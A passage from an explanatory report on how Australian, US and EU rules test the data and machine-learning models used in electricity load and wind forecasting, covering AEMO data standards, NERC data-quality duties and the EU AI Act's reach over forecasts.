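A retrained model can also go into dispatch under an approval granted when the old model was in use. This is because AEMO gives each model an identifier but approves a farm's overall forecast, whichever models produce it. An unchanged average error is poor evidence that the retrained model is safe. One model in SensorFault-Bench became far more fragile after retraining, though its error on clean data barely changed. The operator should rerun the whole list of loss cases after each retraining. A computer can finish the 75 runs overnight.

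AEMO's procedure dates from August 2023, so a reviewer should ask for the edition in force and read it alongside AEMO's incident report on the August 2025 failure. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting Guidelines* (December 2025) require it to report the accuracy of its operational forecasts publicly every quarter. The measures include average bias and RMSE, so a quarterly figure could still hide large errors in a single half-hour. In Western Australia, the energy department's *Operational Forecasting Review* (DEED) examined AEMO's forecasting and proposed publishing accuracy figures, improving documentation and working with several weather providers.

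### Rules that test the data

The strictest numerical rules apply to measurements before they reach a model. AEMO's *Power System Data Communication Standard* (2023) is binding under Australia's electricity rules. It sets tighter limits for data that dispatch uses directly, such as a power station's output, than for data needed only as an input to short-term forecasts, which might include wind speed at a wind farm:

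| Limit | Dispatch data | Forecast inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Age of a numerical reading | 6 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Error in the middle of the instrument's range | 1% | 5% |
| Longest outage of equipment at the site | 6 hours, or 12 with an agreed substitute | 24 hours |
| Longest outage of a facility that relays the data | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total relay outages in 12 months | 2 hours | 6 hours |

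A channel can meet this standard and still cause a large forecast error. If the wind speed is 10 m/s and the sensor reads 10.5 m/s, the error is within 5%, but cubing the speed makes the estimate of available power 16% too high. The accuracy limits apply automatically only to data points that entered service in or after January 2024. Site equipment may send no data for a whole day without breaching the outage limit, and an outage doesn't count if it affects less than 5% of the equipment's data items.

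The rules on quality tags matter even more for models that use a mask. A tag must show a communications failure of 30 seconds or more, or a value that someone has overridden. But for site equipment installed before 7 September 2022 that can't produce tags, the company must "artificially set the quality flag to good". A reviewer should therefore ask which channels have genuine tags and require a separate age check for the others. That check needs some tolerance because equipment may wait up to five minutes before resending a value that has hardly changed.

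NERC's rules are also binding, but they require procedures instead of numerical limits. *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (IRO-018-1(i)) requires a coordinator to have "criteria for evaluating the quality of Real-time data", a way to show that quality to its staff, and a process for resolving problems with whoever supplies the data. The coordinator also needs a monitor that warns staff when the alarm system itself fails. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved this standard and its companion, TOP-010, in 2016, and had NERC raise the risk rating of the coordinators' data-quality duty from medium to high.

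TOP-010-1(i), NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, places similar duties on transmission operators and on balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. NERC's *Technical Rationale* explains that the data-quality criteria may cover readings outside a set range, but each organisation chooses its own limits. A control room could therefore meet the standard with a written procedure that allows readings too old for a five-minute forecast. The reviewer needs to see the procedure's numerical limits as well as proof that it exists.

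Compliance records may not last long enough to replay past outages. Coordinators must keep evidence about their data-quality procedure for the current and previous calendar years, but need to keep operator logs for only 90 days. Anyone who wants to replay last winter's outages has to arrange a separate archive.

Weather services monitor observations in a similar way. The World Meteorological Organization's data quality monitoring system checks whether global forecasting centres receive the reports that stations should send, and compares the readings with short-range forecasts. It can show that a station often fails to report or is persistently biased. This is useful to know before building a load model that depends on the station, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to missing or biased readings.

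### Rules that test the model

AEMO's self-forecast procedure is the closest to a numerical acceptance test for a forecasting model among the documents discussed here. It measures average accuracy in normal operation. AEMO published it "for information purposes only", so it describes what AEMO intends to do and creates no separate legal duty.

NERC's standards also cover the quality of analysis, but only analysis of the grid's present condition and of what would happen if a line or power station failed. A coordinator could meet these standards with a poor forecast of tomorrow's demand. Silverstein was asked in 2023 whether the industry had standards for load forecast accuracy, and said that it had none but should.

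The European Union's AI Act could set a broader requirement for the model itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", and mentions backups as one way to achieve this. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for systems used in electricity supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act gives no error limit in megawatts, so an operator would still have to set its own.

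It is unclear whether these duties would apply to a forecast. In electricity supply, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in managing and operating the supply, which includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A badly wrong demand forecast could contribute to a power cut, which supports including it. However, the Act's introductory text describes safety components in critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for it to function. This counts against including a demand forecast, because dispatch can't function without one, and because reserves and protective equipment can help prevent a forecast error from causing physical harm.

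The second reading seems more natural for an ordinary load forecast. The case for including a forecast is stronger if its output automatically triggers a protective action, such as disconnecting customers. The introductory text helps to interpret the Act but doesn't override its articles, so an operator in the EU should get legal advice on its particular use of the forecast before December 2027.

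### Guidance that tests neither

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI before adopting it, keep people responsible for decisions, and make sure essential equipment can keep running safely if the AI fails.

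The advice is voluntary and sets no test for data or models, but an operator can turn it into specific duties in a contract with a forecast provider. The contract could require notice before every update, access to the inputs behind any forecast, and the right to return to the previous version. In Australia, AEMO deals only with the owners of wind and solar farms, not with the firms that produce their forecasts, so the owners would have to obtain those terms.
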